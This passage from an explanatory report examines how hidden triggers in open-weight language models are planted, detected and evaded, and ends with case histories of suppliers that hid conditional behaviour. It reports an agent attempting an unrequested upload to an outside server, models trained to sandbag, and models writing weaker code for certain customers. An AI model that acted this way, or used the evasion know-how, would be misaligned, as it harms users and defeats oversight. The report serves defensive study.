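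*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, from November 2026, describes a method of checking a suspect model without running it. The method applies to a model fine-tuned from a trusted original. It subtracts the original weights from the new ones, which leaves the change that fine-tuning made. If the fine-tuning taught the model to react to a particular word, that change should have an unusually large effect on how the early layers process the word.

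A simple ranking of tokens by the size of this effect doesn't work, because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever its purpose. Two unrelated clean models gave scores with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

z = (score in the suspect model − average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

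For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" had the highest z of 49,152 tokens. The method ranked part of the trigger first in all 14 ordinary test cases across two model families. An owner who learned the word could delete it from every prompt. When the researcher tried this on six models, the trigger's average success rate fell from 100% to 5%.

None of these tests used a model with more than about 0.5 billion parameters, and the method may not work on much larger ones. Another detector that examines only weights separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion it scored 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A developer who knows how this method works may also be able to defeat it, and the same is probably true of many other detectors.

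### The missing clean reference

The subtraction method requires a version of the same model that is known to be free of triggers. A company that downloads a stranger's adaptation of Qwen can use Alibaba's original. But if the company suspects Alibaba, it has no trusted original to subtract.

A publisher often releases both a base model and a version trained for chat, but comparing their weights shows only what changed. If the publisher planted a trigger during pretraining, both versions may contain it, and subtracting one set of weights from the other could remove the evidence. Comparing this year's model with last year's has the same weakness, and the two may also have different designs. These methods are therefore better at detecting triggers added by people who adapt a model than triggers planted by its original publisher.

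One way around this is to use another publisher's model. Haselhorst and colleagues propose training a public model, called the anchor, to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wide range of prompts and look for those on which the models' internal activity differs most.

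In the Harry Potter model, this exposed prompts about the books and prompts expressing obsession with other fictional series, though neither kind set off the payload. When the researchers tried to train the model to evade the method, the trigger worked less than half the time. They tried this with only one trigger, so other developers might do better.

The method worked much less well with an anchor from another company. The researchers re-examined two altered Qwen models, one that gave sexist answers to racist prompts and one that turned romantic towards distressed users. Prompts that set off the payload scored about 7 to 10 standard deviations above ordinary ones with a Qwen anchor, but only about 3 to 4 above with a Llama anchor. For the romantic model, one of the two scoring rules put no relevant group of prompts in its top ten. Unaltered models from different companies also differ in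 many harmless ways, which an auditor would have to sort through.

The anchor method is also poor at finding arbitrary strings, because no ordinary prompts resemble them. Microsoft's scanner works best on these triggers, provided the model has memorised them. Clean results from two such different methods are stronger evidence than two from the same method, but Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result doesn't prove there is no trigger.

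### Triggers learned in pretraining

Most of these tests use triggers planted during fine-tuning, but a publisher can plant one earlier, during pretraining. The French research institute Inria did this with its Gaperon models, whose Latin triggers, described above, switch the output to French or German. Because Inria declared the triggers, researchers can study what a trigger from pretraining looks like inside a model.

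Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied attention heads, the small components that pass information between words. They replaced each head's activity in one run of the model with its activity from another and measured how much the output changed. They used this to identify the ten heads that mattered most to the trigger and the ten that mattered most when the model continued ordinary French or German text. Between three and six heads were on both lists, depending on the model and language. Two unrelated lists would usually have no heads in common.

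The trigger therefore seems to work largely by using parts the model already had for choosing a language. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that detectors which look for abnormal internal activity can miss triggers like this one. Such detectors may also miss a trigger that makes a model write insecure code, since any model trained on public code has seen plenty of it. But a language switch is an unusually natural payload for a bilingual model, and the researchers leave open whether harmful payloads work in the same way.

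Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, broke the models' internal activity down into thousands of simpler features. In the 8-billion-parameter model, some single features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the team found these features by comparing prompts with and without the known trigger, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do. Many features that detected the trigger well had little effect on the output, and the model still changed language when the team switched them off.

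Antoun and colleagues also tried Apertus, a Swiss model whose training data contained 50 conversations meant to plant a German-language trigger, each repeated twice. In early tests the trigger didn't work reliably, possibly because there were too few examples. A publisher planting a trigger in secret would have to check that it worked, and might need more examples than it expected.

An owner may be able to weaken a trigger without finding it. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained six models, each containing up to eight triggers, to ignore one trigger at a time. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, removing the trigger for German also suppressed the one for French, as did removing triggers that changed the output to capitals or lower case. The same amount of training on text without triggers had no such effect.

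This suggests that an owner could plant a harmless trigger and then remove it, in the hope of disabling any others. The removal training used about 84 million tokens, which many organisations could afford for a small model. But triggers that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other kinds. The team's triggers also all had the same format, and a publisher's trigger might look quite different. If the method worked, nobody would learn that there had been a trigger, and the publisher's release history would stay clean.

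### What cryptography rules out

Some triggers may be impossible for any practical scanner to detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for certain classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as to the last digits of the amount.

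Their broadest result applies to any classifier. The company adds a check for a digital signature hidden in small details of the input. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. The proof needs only the standard assumption that secure digital signatures exist, but it covers only auditors who can query the model without seeing inside it (the black-box setting). Someone with the weights might notice the signature check, even though they couldn't forge a signature.

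Open weights put the auditor in the white-box setting. According to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), an auditor in this setting sees every weight and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that backdoors are undetectable in this setting for only two simple designs, both with a single hidden layer that starts from random numbers. To plant the backdoor, the trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data but chooses those numbers dishonestly.

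The proof for networks with random Fourier features assumes that Continuous Learning With Errors is too hard to solve efficiently, and the proof for random ReLU networks assumes the same of Sparse PCA. Both problems involve, roughly, finding a faint pattern in a large amount of random-looking data. In each case, if the assumption holds, no efficient test can tell the altered model from an unaltered one.

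Outsiders who reran the training of such a network with the trainer's own random numbers would get the same altered model, so their check would not reveal the alteration. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together.

Neither white-box proof covers a language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proofs need weights drawn from a known random distribution, which a pretrained model doesn't have. Later research extends the idea to pretrained image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* extends it to a class of deeper networks, where the triggers would stay hidden even from an auditor with unlimited computing power.

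For language models, researchers have proposed using indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that hides how a program works but still lets it run. The technique is still impractical. The proofs give good reason to doubt that a universal scanner is possible, but they don't show that anyone can build an undetectable trigger into a working chatbot.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that ordinary poisoning can't provide this kind of protection. If the publisher plants a trigger only by labelling which training examples should set off the payload, the model has to learn the rule from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard to teach the model. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters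 gave the same result.

The defender in Kaneko's proof already has examples of inputs that set off the trigger. Investigators might have some after an attack, but nobody outside the publisher has any while the trigger is dormant. An ordinary trigger may therefore be very hard to find before an attack, even if it is easy to reconstruct afterward. The proof also doesn't cover a publisher that writes the trigger directly into the weights or manipulates the random numbers used in training.

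### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose an analyst has a 5% suspicion that a new model contains a trigger, and a scan finds nothing. If the scanner catches 88% of triggers like this one, it misses 12%. A clean model always passes, if we take Microsoft's lack of false alarms at face value. The suspicion after the scan is then:

0.05 × 0.12 / (0.05 × 0.12 + 0.95) = 0.6%

If the trigger is of an unfamiliar kind that the scanner catches only 20% of the time, the same clean result lowers the suspicion to just 4.0%. The 20% is a guess for illustration. An analyst who thinks the two kinds are equally likely should use a detection rate of 54%:

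| Kind of trigger | Detection rate | Suspicion after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 88% | 0.6% |
| Equally likely to be either | 54% | 2.4% |
| Unfamiliar | 20% | 4.0% |

For a secret string that doesn't leak, even the bottom row gives better evidence than a clean record of use. In the previous section's estimate, a year of heavy use had a less than 0.1% chance of finding such a string, so a clean year would leave the suspicion at almost exactly 5%. But for a trigger based on a common topic with an obvious payload, the estimated chance of finding it through ordinary use was 40% to 85%, so a year of user complaints might reveal more than a scanner built to find fixed phrases.

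Scanning every release adds less than one might hope, because the scans share the blind spots discussed earlier. With a trigger of the unfamiliar kind in each of five releases, five clean scans would lower the suspicion to 1.7% if each scan had an independent chance of detecting its trigger, but would leave it at 4.0% if the publisher used the same design each time.

An alarm is harder to interpret, because 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 20%, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 13 set off the scanner. If the rate were 1%, an alarm from the scanner that catches 88% of triggers would raise the suspicion from 5% to about 82%. If the rate were 20%, the suspicion would rise to only 19%. But Microsoft's scanner also outputs a candidate trigger, which the owner can type in to see what happens.

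All these figures assume that the publisher didn't prepare for the scan. A publisher can run any public scanner on its own model before release, and a dishonest one would probably not release a model that failed. A clean result from a scanner that was already public at release may therefore be very weak evidence that a careful publisher planted no triggers. Running newer scanners on old releases largely avoids this problem.

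## Tests of released models from established publishers

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that an original publisher secretly planted a harmful trigger in weights it released. Inria's Gaperon models contain triggers, but they were harmless and Inria declared them.

However, four companies have reported behavior that resembles a hidden trigger. Three reported that Chinese models write less secure code when the prompt names certain customers, and the fourth reported that a Chinese model tried to upload a file to Beijing. All four have a commercial interest in such findings, and none has shown that a publisher intended the behavior.

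### DeepSeek-R1 and political customers

CrowdStrike, a security software company, tested DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. It ran the downloaded weights itself, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the results. Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of the instruction that came before them. One version told the model it was writing code for an industrial control system based in Tibet, and another named no customer. The customer had no bearing on any of the tasks. The researchers sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

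R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the instruction named no customer, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for the control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls several such differences statistically significant, including those for Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong, but its post gives no error bars. The design implies 250 answers for each version of the instruction. If those answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the Tibet gap would be about 1 to 16 percentage points.

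Chance could produce some gaps of this kind. In a comparison of 120 customers with a baseline, about six should pass the usual 5% test for significance even if none has any effect. CrowdStrike's best evidence is that the customers it names are all subjects Beijing considers sensitive, whereas chance results would be scattered across the list. Readers would need the results for all 120 customers to check this.

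CrowdStrike used another language model to grade the code. The grader correctly identified vulnerable code in 91% of a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded. Its mistakes could explain part of the gap only if they were more common for some customers than for others, which might happen if comments in the code mentioned Tibet.

The refusals were much easier to see. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole program in its written reasoning, while Western models almost always complied. Because there was no outside filter, the refusals must come from the weights.

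In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes a failed attempt to replicate the finding about insecure code, but cautions that the method may have caused the failure.

### Booz Allen's five models

In May 2026 the US government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton ran a similar test on four Chinese models and one American one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports more than 2,800 trials. In its headline result, the vulnerability score for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 130% higher when the code was written for a US federal agency than when it was written for nobody in particular. The score rose by 20% and 5% for two other Chinese models, didn't change for the fourth, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and fell by 18% for Claude.

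The technical appendix gives a larger total of 3,389 runs, but Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities because of refusals. If those were spread evenly over five models and 27 versions of the instruction, each combination would have seven or eight programs. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, which is still not many. If ten programs for a neutral customer had 10 flaws in total and ten for a federal agency had 23, the rise would be 130%. Two or three unusually bad programs could account for most of it.

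Neither document gives error bars or significance tests for these changes. The 130% rise may well be real, but a 5% rise in samples of this size is probably indistinguishable from no change. Booz Allen's claim that three of the four Chinese models wrote worse code for the US government depends on that 5% rise.

Booz Allen designed its controls better than it reported its results. It included neutral customers, such as a local restaurant and a football fan club, and gave the models matching tasks about China and Russia. According to the appendix, every Chinese model refused the tasks about China and accepted the same tasks about Russia. This appears to conflict with Booz Allen's own chart of refusals on tasks related to China, where two of the five models, at least one of which must be Chinese, refused 8% of the time or less.

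Claude's result can't show that American models are generally free of the problem. Kimi, a Chinese model, didn't change either, so the differences may be between developers rather than countries. Claude is also not an open-weight model, so a ministry choosing between Qwen and an American open-weight model has no comparison to use. Booz Allen's list of instructions included one for a Chinese government agency, but its published comparison covers only American customers, so readers can't tell whether Claude writes worse code for the Chinese government.

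Booz Allen acknowledges that it has no proof anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, and that it didn't see the models insert backdoors. It still recommends banning Chinese models from US government systems and critical infrastructure. It has a commercial interest because it has invested in tools for testing foreign models. An OECD database of AI incidents also lists the finding, but its entry, *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), is an automatically generated summary of Booz Allen's report and adds no evidence.

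### Hirundo's secret-storage app

The most careful of the three coding studies comes from Hirundo, a company that sells modifications to open models. In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, Luria (2026) reports that Hirundo repeatedly asked Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service, where users sign up, log in and store a secret, changing only the customer. Hirundo then ran each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark, so the results don't depend on a grader's opinion.

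The model built 190 apps for each named customer and 380 for neutral ones. In a smaller test that also told the model to follow security practices, it built 70 for the US contractor and 140 for neutral customers. Hirundo then altered the weights to remove the model's pro-Beijing political training and repeated everything. Antipov (2026), in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*, gives the rates before and after. The intervals below are rough calculations from those rates and the sample sizes:

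| Comparison | Original model | 95% interval for the gap | Modified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable apps: US against Chinese defence contractor | 70% against 59% | 1 to 21 points | 56% against 55% |
| Apps that leak users' secrets: Hong Kong democracy group against neutral customers | 47% against 37% | 1 to 19 points | 26% against 30% |
| Hackable apps with a security instruction: US defence contractor against neutral customers | 74% against 59% | 2 to 28 points | 49% against 48% |

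Hirundo's headline figure of 19% is the relative size of the first gap, since 70% is 19% more than 59%. All three gaps are statistically significant by the usual test, but the lower end of each interval is close to zero.

The choice of task also limits what the gaps show. The anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) points out that Hirundo picked this task because it had the clearest gap among 11 it tried on a small scale. Even if customers made no difference, there would be about a 43% chance that at least one of 11 tasks showed a statistically significant gap at the 5% level. The main experiment guards against this if all its apps were new. Even then, the result applies to one task on one model, and the typical gap across coding tasks is probably smaller.

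Hirundo presents the modified model as proof that the weakness lies in the weights. Hirundo ran the model itself, so a repeatable effect had to come from the weights. It is less clear whether political training caused the weakness. The gap between the American and Chinese contractors shrank by 10 points, but the 95% interval for that change runs from about −4 to 24 points, so it could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for the Hong Kong group, where the interval runs from about 2 to 26 points.

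The modification also made the code safer for customers with no political connection. Leaks in the neutral apps fell from 37% to 30%, and hackable neutral apps in the test with security instructions fell from 59% to 48%. Removing a bias against Beijing's opponents shouldn't make an app for a football fan club safer, so the extra training may have improved the model's code in general. A fair comparison would need a second copy of the model given the same amount of unrelated training.

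In *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, the security commentator Uren (2026) advises reading Hirundo's research sceptically because it favours the company's business. Uren adds that the code was poor for everyone, since more than half the apps failed even for the Chinese contractor. Antipov reports that an independent check cast doubt on Hirundo's conclusions. By 1 November, however, anoni.net had found no third-party replication and no reply from Alibaba's Qwen team.

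### The attempted upload to Beijing

In October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere, which sells its own AI models, reported what looked like espionage by Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, as part of a Microsoft benchmark. According to *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026), the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools were available and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud address in Beijing. It had just written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no outside connection.

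This happened in fewer than one call in 100,000. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. That is evidence against a reliable trigger in the prompt, which should have set off the same payload again. The publisher could still have trained the payload to appear only occasionally, but an attacker would have little use for a payload that sent a meaningless test string.

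The security company Check Point then replayed the unfinished upload command 64 times to see where the model would send the file (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). The replays produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid, according to Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*. A model trained to send files to one server should have named that server far more consistently.

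Wes points out that each replay begins after the model has already started its command, so it shows where an upload might go but not how often the model would start one on its own. Cohere's own experiments have the same limitation. When Cohere gave the model the start of a command, between 23% and 36% of the completions tried to reach an address where cloud servers collect temporary access keys. A model might learn to do this from security exercises in its training data. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) cites researchers who think a quirk of training is more likely than espionage, and Cohere can't tell which explanation is right.

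When Cornelißen (2026) described the incident the next day in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, Alibaba had not commented, and people had downloaded the model more than three million times in about two months. Few of them would have seen the behaviour, and those who did would probably have assumed the model had made a mistake. Cohere found it by recording what the model did in a closed environment and reading the logs.

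### Planted, learned by accident, or noise

The coding results have four possible explanations, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | Why the code gets worse | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | The publisher trained the model to write weak code for certain customers | Training data that pairs those customers with insecure code |
| Side effect of political training | The model learned to treat certain groups as bad, and this spread to its code | Political training that contains no code produces the same gap in another model |
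| Sensitivity to wording | Almost any change to the prompt alters the code | Irrelevant customers produce gaps just as large |
| Chance | It doesn't get worse | The gap disappears in a large new sample |

Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out. A tester would choose the customers and the task in advance, publish the choice and build new apps. If the true gap is 11 points, a test with 190 apps per customer has only about a 62% chance of finding it significant, and raising that to 80% would take about 290 per customer. One failed replication of an effect this small is therefore weak evidence that the effect doesn't exist.

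Sensitivity to wording is harder to rule out, as the false leads in Jane Street's contest showed. A football fan club and an American defence contractor differ in much more than nationality. A model might write longer programs for a defence contractor, with more places for mistakes. Anoni.net reports that Hirundo's modified model still had one significant gap between the US contractor and neutral customers, which Hirundo interprets as a response to the type of organisation rather than the country. Testers could compare defence contractors from twenty countries, including several that have no dispute with Beijing. If the results for the American contractor fell in the middle of the range, politics would be a poor explanation for the gap.

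CrowdStrike thinks R1's insecure code is more likely a side effect of other training, and considers it unlikely that the model was deliberately trained to write it. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a publisher that also runs a chatbot in China has good reason to train its models to comply. That training might also teach a model to associate "Uyghurs" or "Falun Gong" with something bad, and to perform worse when a prompt contains those words. Researchers call this kind of spread from narrow training to unrelated behaviour emergent misalignment.

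In Hirundo's test, the US contractor's apps were hackable only 11 percentage points more often than the Chinese contractor's, and ready-made attacks broke into both. That would be a strange trigger for an attacker to want. Anyone could exploit those flaws, including China's rivals. A publisher planning a betrayal would presumably want a flaw that appeared reliably and that only it knew how to use, although a small statistical bias would be easier to deny.

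Hirundo's experiment also fits a side effect better than it fits the "early evidence of backdoors" that Luria sees in the earlier studies. According to Hirundo, the modification used no programming tasks and no customers from the experiment. If removing political attitudes closed the gap, those attitudes were probably part of the cause. But this is only suggestive, because training a model to ignore one trigger sometimes disables others. A stronger test would be to train a model that has no gap on political answers that contain no code, and see whether its code gets worse for the same customers.

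Testing a model's outputs cannot settle what its publisher intended, because two models could have identical weights even though one publisher wanted the gap and the other never noticed it. Evidence of intent would have to come from training data, internal messages or a witness. Luria argues that the customer ends up with the same weak app whatever the cause, which is right for an organisation deciding whether to use Qwen3-Coder today. The cause matters more when the organisation is deciding how far to trust Alibaba's next model. An accident in political training is little evidence of whether the publisher would plant a secret string. An organisation can guard against ordinary flaws by testing all the code before using it.

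### What government evaluators have looked for

Government institutes have more access and weaker commercial incentives than these companies, but they have published little about hidden triggers in released models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House explicitly asked the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate foreign AI systems, including for "the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior".

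CAISI's evaluation of three DeepSeek models, published that September, found serious weaknesses but didn't include a search for secret triggers. Agents built on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had slipped into their work. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. These weaknesses let outsiders misuse or take over a model. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives more often. None of these findings shows that DeepSeek had planted anything.

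The UK's AI Security Institute has worked more on methods. It helped Anthropic run the experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger. In another exercise, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to perform badly on purpose under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify them but couldn't do so reliably. Since the institute got this result with models it had altered itself, it has good reason not to declare anyone else's model free of triggers.

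Neither institute appears to have publicly confirmed a planted trigger in a publisher's release, or to have certified that a release has none. Their silence is weaker evidence that releases are clean than a university's would be, because a government that found a trigger in a foreign model might warn only its own agencies, or keep the discovery secret to protect its methods or in the hope of using the trigger.

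### Whether "clean" is the right word

The big publishers all have clean histories in the sense used so far. This includes Alibaba and DeepSeek, since the testers who raised the alarm did not establish intent. But this sense leaves out some conditional behaviour that publishers almost certainly trained on purpose. Interpretic AI, another company that publishes modified versions of Qwen, put 113 politically sensitive questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese. Another language model judged 98 of the answers (87%) to be censored, according to anoni.net. This censorship depends on the topic and is stored in the weights, much like a planted trigger. People don't usually call it one, because it is widely known and easy to see.

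Qwen's history is therefore not clean for a user who wants a model with no politically conditioned behaviour, although nobody has confirmed any secret sabotage. The two problems also need different tests. Asking about Taiwan reveals censorship in minutes but would not detect a random string that makes the model leak a password.

The choice of tool can matter just as much. Antipov reports that Hirundo also ran Semgrep, an ordinary code scanner, over 1,840 of the apps. With the rules Hirundo used, Semgrep flagged two of them, while BaxBench's attacks broke into 1,144 (62%).

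Testing has also been uneven. All three coding studies looked for bias against Beijing's opponents, and American companies with an interest in the result ran two of them. CrowdStrike included two Western open-weight models, but it published their ordinary error rates without showing how their code changed for political customers. Nobody appears to have run a comparable study of whether American open models write worse code for Chinese ministries or Iranian banks. This uneven testing is partly why the American publishers' histories look cleaner on this point.

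## Case histories: trusted suppliers that hid conditional behaviour

Nobody has caught an original publisher secretly planting a harmful trigger, so there is no record of how such a publisher behaves beforehand or what happens to it afterwards. The closest evidence comes from other industries, where suppliers of cipher machines, cars, software and pagers have distributed products that behaved well under some conditions and badly under others.

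### Crypto AG's two kinds of machine

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, which used them to protect diplomatic and military messages. From 1970 the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company. Miller (2020), in *The intelligence coup of the century*, used a classified CIA history to show how the owners and America's National Security Agency (NSA) rigged the machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages.

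Crypto AG owed its reputation to its founder, Boris Hagelin, whose portable cipher machine American troops had carried in the Second World War. Hagelin began cooperating with American intelligence in 1951, at first by selling the best models only to countries that Washington approved. In 1967 the company released a machine whose inner workings the NSA had designed. From then on, it sold secure machines to friendly governments and weak ones to everyone else, so the hidden condition was the customer's identity.

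Because these were separate machines, a friendly government could learn nothing about the others by testing its own, however thoroughly. But if all users of an open-weights model download the same file, the publisher has to put both behaviours in that file, where any user could in principle find them.

Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of Miller's investigation, gives the agencies' requirements for a planted weakness. It had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if found, "easily masked as implementation or human errors". A similar excuse worked in 1982, when Argentina suspected that its machines had exposed its messages during the Falklands War. An adviser who secretly worked for the agencies flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated speech scrambler, and Argentina kept buying the machines.

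Some employees came close to the truth. One engineer apparently repaired the weakness in Syria's machines without permission, and the company fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. Two others worked out that they could break one machine's code by comparing just 100 characters of coded text with the original message.

Swiss authorities investigated Crypto AG twice. According to GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the company's former head of research told the federal police in 1977 that it was building weaknesses into its machines for German and American intelligence. The army's signals office didn't obtain a suitable machine until 1982. A year later, the office could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the machine's circuits didn't match its manual.

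The second inquiry came after Iran had held a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, for nine months. Bühler knew nothing about the weaknesses but came home suspicious and talked to the press. The police questioned Bühler and 20 other people, only two of whom could offer more than hearsay about manipulation. They ended the inquiry in 1995 without establishing who owned the company.

Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had reliable information about the company's owners and its weak machines from autumn 1993, but it told the police that it had no sign of foreign intelligence behind the company. It wanted to exploit the weaknesses itself to read other countries' messages.

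The public had no firm confirmation until 2020, 53 years after the first NSA-designed machine. By then the company's customer list had become a reason to trust it. Andreas Linde, a Swedish entrepreneur who bought the brand and the international business in 2018, had dismissed the allegations as "just rumors". He assumed that the governments still using the machines had tested them and would have left if they had found anything wrong, and those governments may have assumed the same about one another.

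### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen's hidden behaviour depended on whether anyone was testing the car. In a statement of facts agreed with the US Department of Justice, the company admitted that managers developing a diesel engine around 2006 realised it couldn't both meet new American limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers. Engineers working for them wrote software that recognised the standard driving pattern of the official test. The car kept its emissions within the limit during a test, but switched to another mode on the road and sometimes emitted 35 times the limit.

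Volkswagen's software reversed the usual design of a hidden trigger, because it behaved well only under a rare condition and badly on almost every ordinary trip. The US Environmental Protection Agency's summary, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, puts the number of American cars with such software at about 590,000. Their owners drove them for years without noticing, since drivers don't measure their exhaust.

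Passing the official test was almost no evidence of a clean engine, because a car with software that reduced emissions only during testing would pass too. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of three cars on the road and found that two, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014 and spent more than a year giving regulators false explanations and offering repairs that didn't address the real cause. In August 2015 an employee told the regulators about the software, against supervisors' instructions.

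Many people at Volkswagen had known by then. When engineers objected in 2006, a supervisor told them to go ahead and not to get caught. In 2012 parts began to fail in some cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They used a document to explain this to two more supervisors, who told them to destroy it. The next year a supervisor approved refined software that also checked the angle of the steering wheel, since nobody turns the wheel on a test stand. Volkswagen later added this to existing cars during maintenance and told customers that the update was an improvement.

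A large publisher might therefore be able to keep a trigger secret even if many employees knew about it. Planting one might also take fewer people than Volkswagen's software did, since a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough.

The supervisors in the statement all ranked below Volkswagen's management board. Reputation models usually treat a company as a single player that weighs a gain against the loss of its whole business, but a manager or engineer bears only a small part of that loss. In the earlier example, the threat of lost business deters a publisher from using a trigger for any gain below $540 million. An employee whose career is worth $5 million and who faces the same 30% chance of exposure has an expected loss of only $1.5 million. A $2 million bribe might persuade that employee to plant a trigger, unless the risk of prison also deterred them.

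### node-ipc and the invasion of Ukraine

The free software package node-ipc lets programs exchange messages. Other developers build it into their own products, and in early 2022 it had about a million downloads a week. Its maintainer, who uses the name RIAEvangelist, had a good record of roughly eight years, judging by the dates in the package directory ecosyste.ms.

*Alert* (2022), by the software security company Snyk, reports that on 7 March 2022, eleven days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the maintainer released a version that looked up the location of the computer it was running on. If the location was in Russia or Belarus, the code tried to overwrite the computer's files with a heart emoji. The maintainer had encoded the names of the two countries, so a simple text search would miss them, and the documentation didn't mention the new behaviour. The code also chose at random whether to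 act and did nothing about five times in eight, which would have made the damage harder to reproduce.

Someone reported the code publicly, and the maintainer released a version without it. The two harmful versions had been available for less than 24 hours. A week later the maintainer added a milder protest to the stable version. This code left a text file about the war on users' desktops, and it reached people who had installed the Unity game engine.

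The earlier releases contained no warning signs because the reason for the sabotage didn't yet exist. Snyk describes the releases of the previous nine months as genuine improvements. Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of a supplier that turned from honest to malicious.

But the maintainer could act on a new motive within days only because many systems install updates automatically. Snyk advised users to pin the package to an older, harmless version, and anyone who had already done so was safe. A publisher of open weights would take much longer to act on a new motive, unless it had planted a suitable trigger before the war.

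### XZ Utils and the helpful contributor

The attacker who put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression tool included in most Linux systems, built up a good record only as preparation. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) recounts that someone using the name Jia Tan spent over two years as a diligent, effective contributor and eventually became a maintainer. Jia Tan then hid a backdoor that waited for secret commands at the start of a remote login. Several experts suspect that a state was responsible, according to TechRepublic's *XZ Utils Supply Chain Attack*.

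Jia Tan's useful contributions were weak evidence of honesty, because an attacker also had to make them to gain control. They took little effort compared with the value of secret access to a large share of the world's servers. The project's longer record was even weaker evidence, since a different maintainer had earned it. The equivalent at an AI company would be an employee who does two years of good work, gains access to the training data and then poisons it. The company's releases from before that employee arrived would be almost irrelevant.

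The security company Duo dates the first malicious version to February 2024, and the backdoor lasted about five weeks. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it by accident after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual. If the attacker had written faster code, the backdoor might have reached the stable versions of major Linux systems.

TechTarget reports that the complete backdoor was in the packaged downloads but not in the project's public source code. Anyone who read only the public code, however carefully, would have missed part of it.

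Freund wasn't sure at first whether Jia Tan had planted the backdoor or someone else had broken into Jia Tan's computer. Freund thought a break-in less likely because Jia Tan had discussed related "fixes" with other developers. A later attack on node-ipc shows that such doubts are reasonable. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-3744* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, an intruder used a compromised maintainer account on 14 May 2026 to publish three versions that stole passwords and access keys. The security company Wiz found that this code, too, was absent from the public source.

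Both the package's own maintainer and an intruder have therefore attacked it. The maintainer's attack is evidence about whether to trust the maintainer. An intruder could compromise an honest supplier just as easily, so the second attack is evidence about how well the maintainers protect their accounts.

### The pagers in Lebanon

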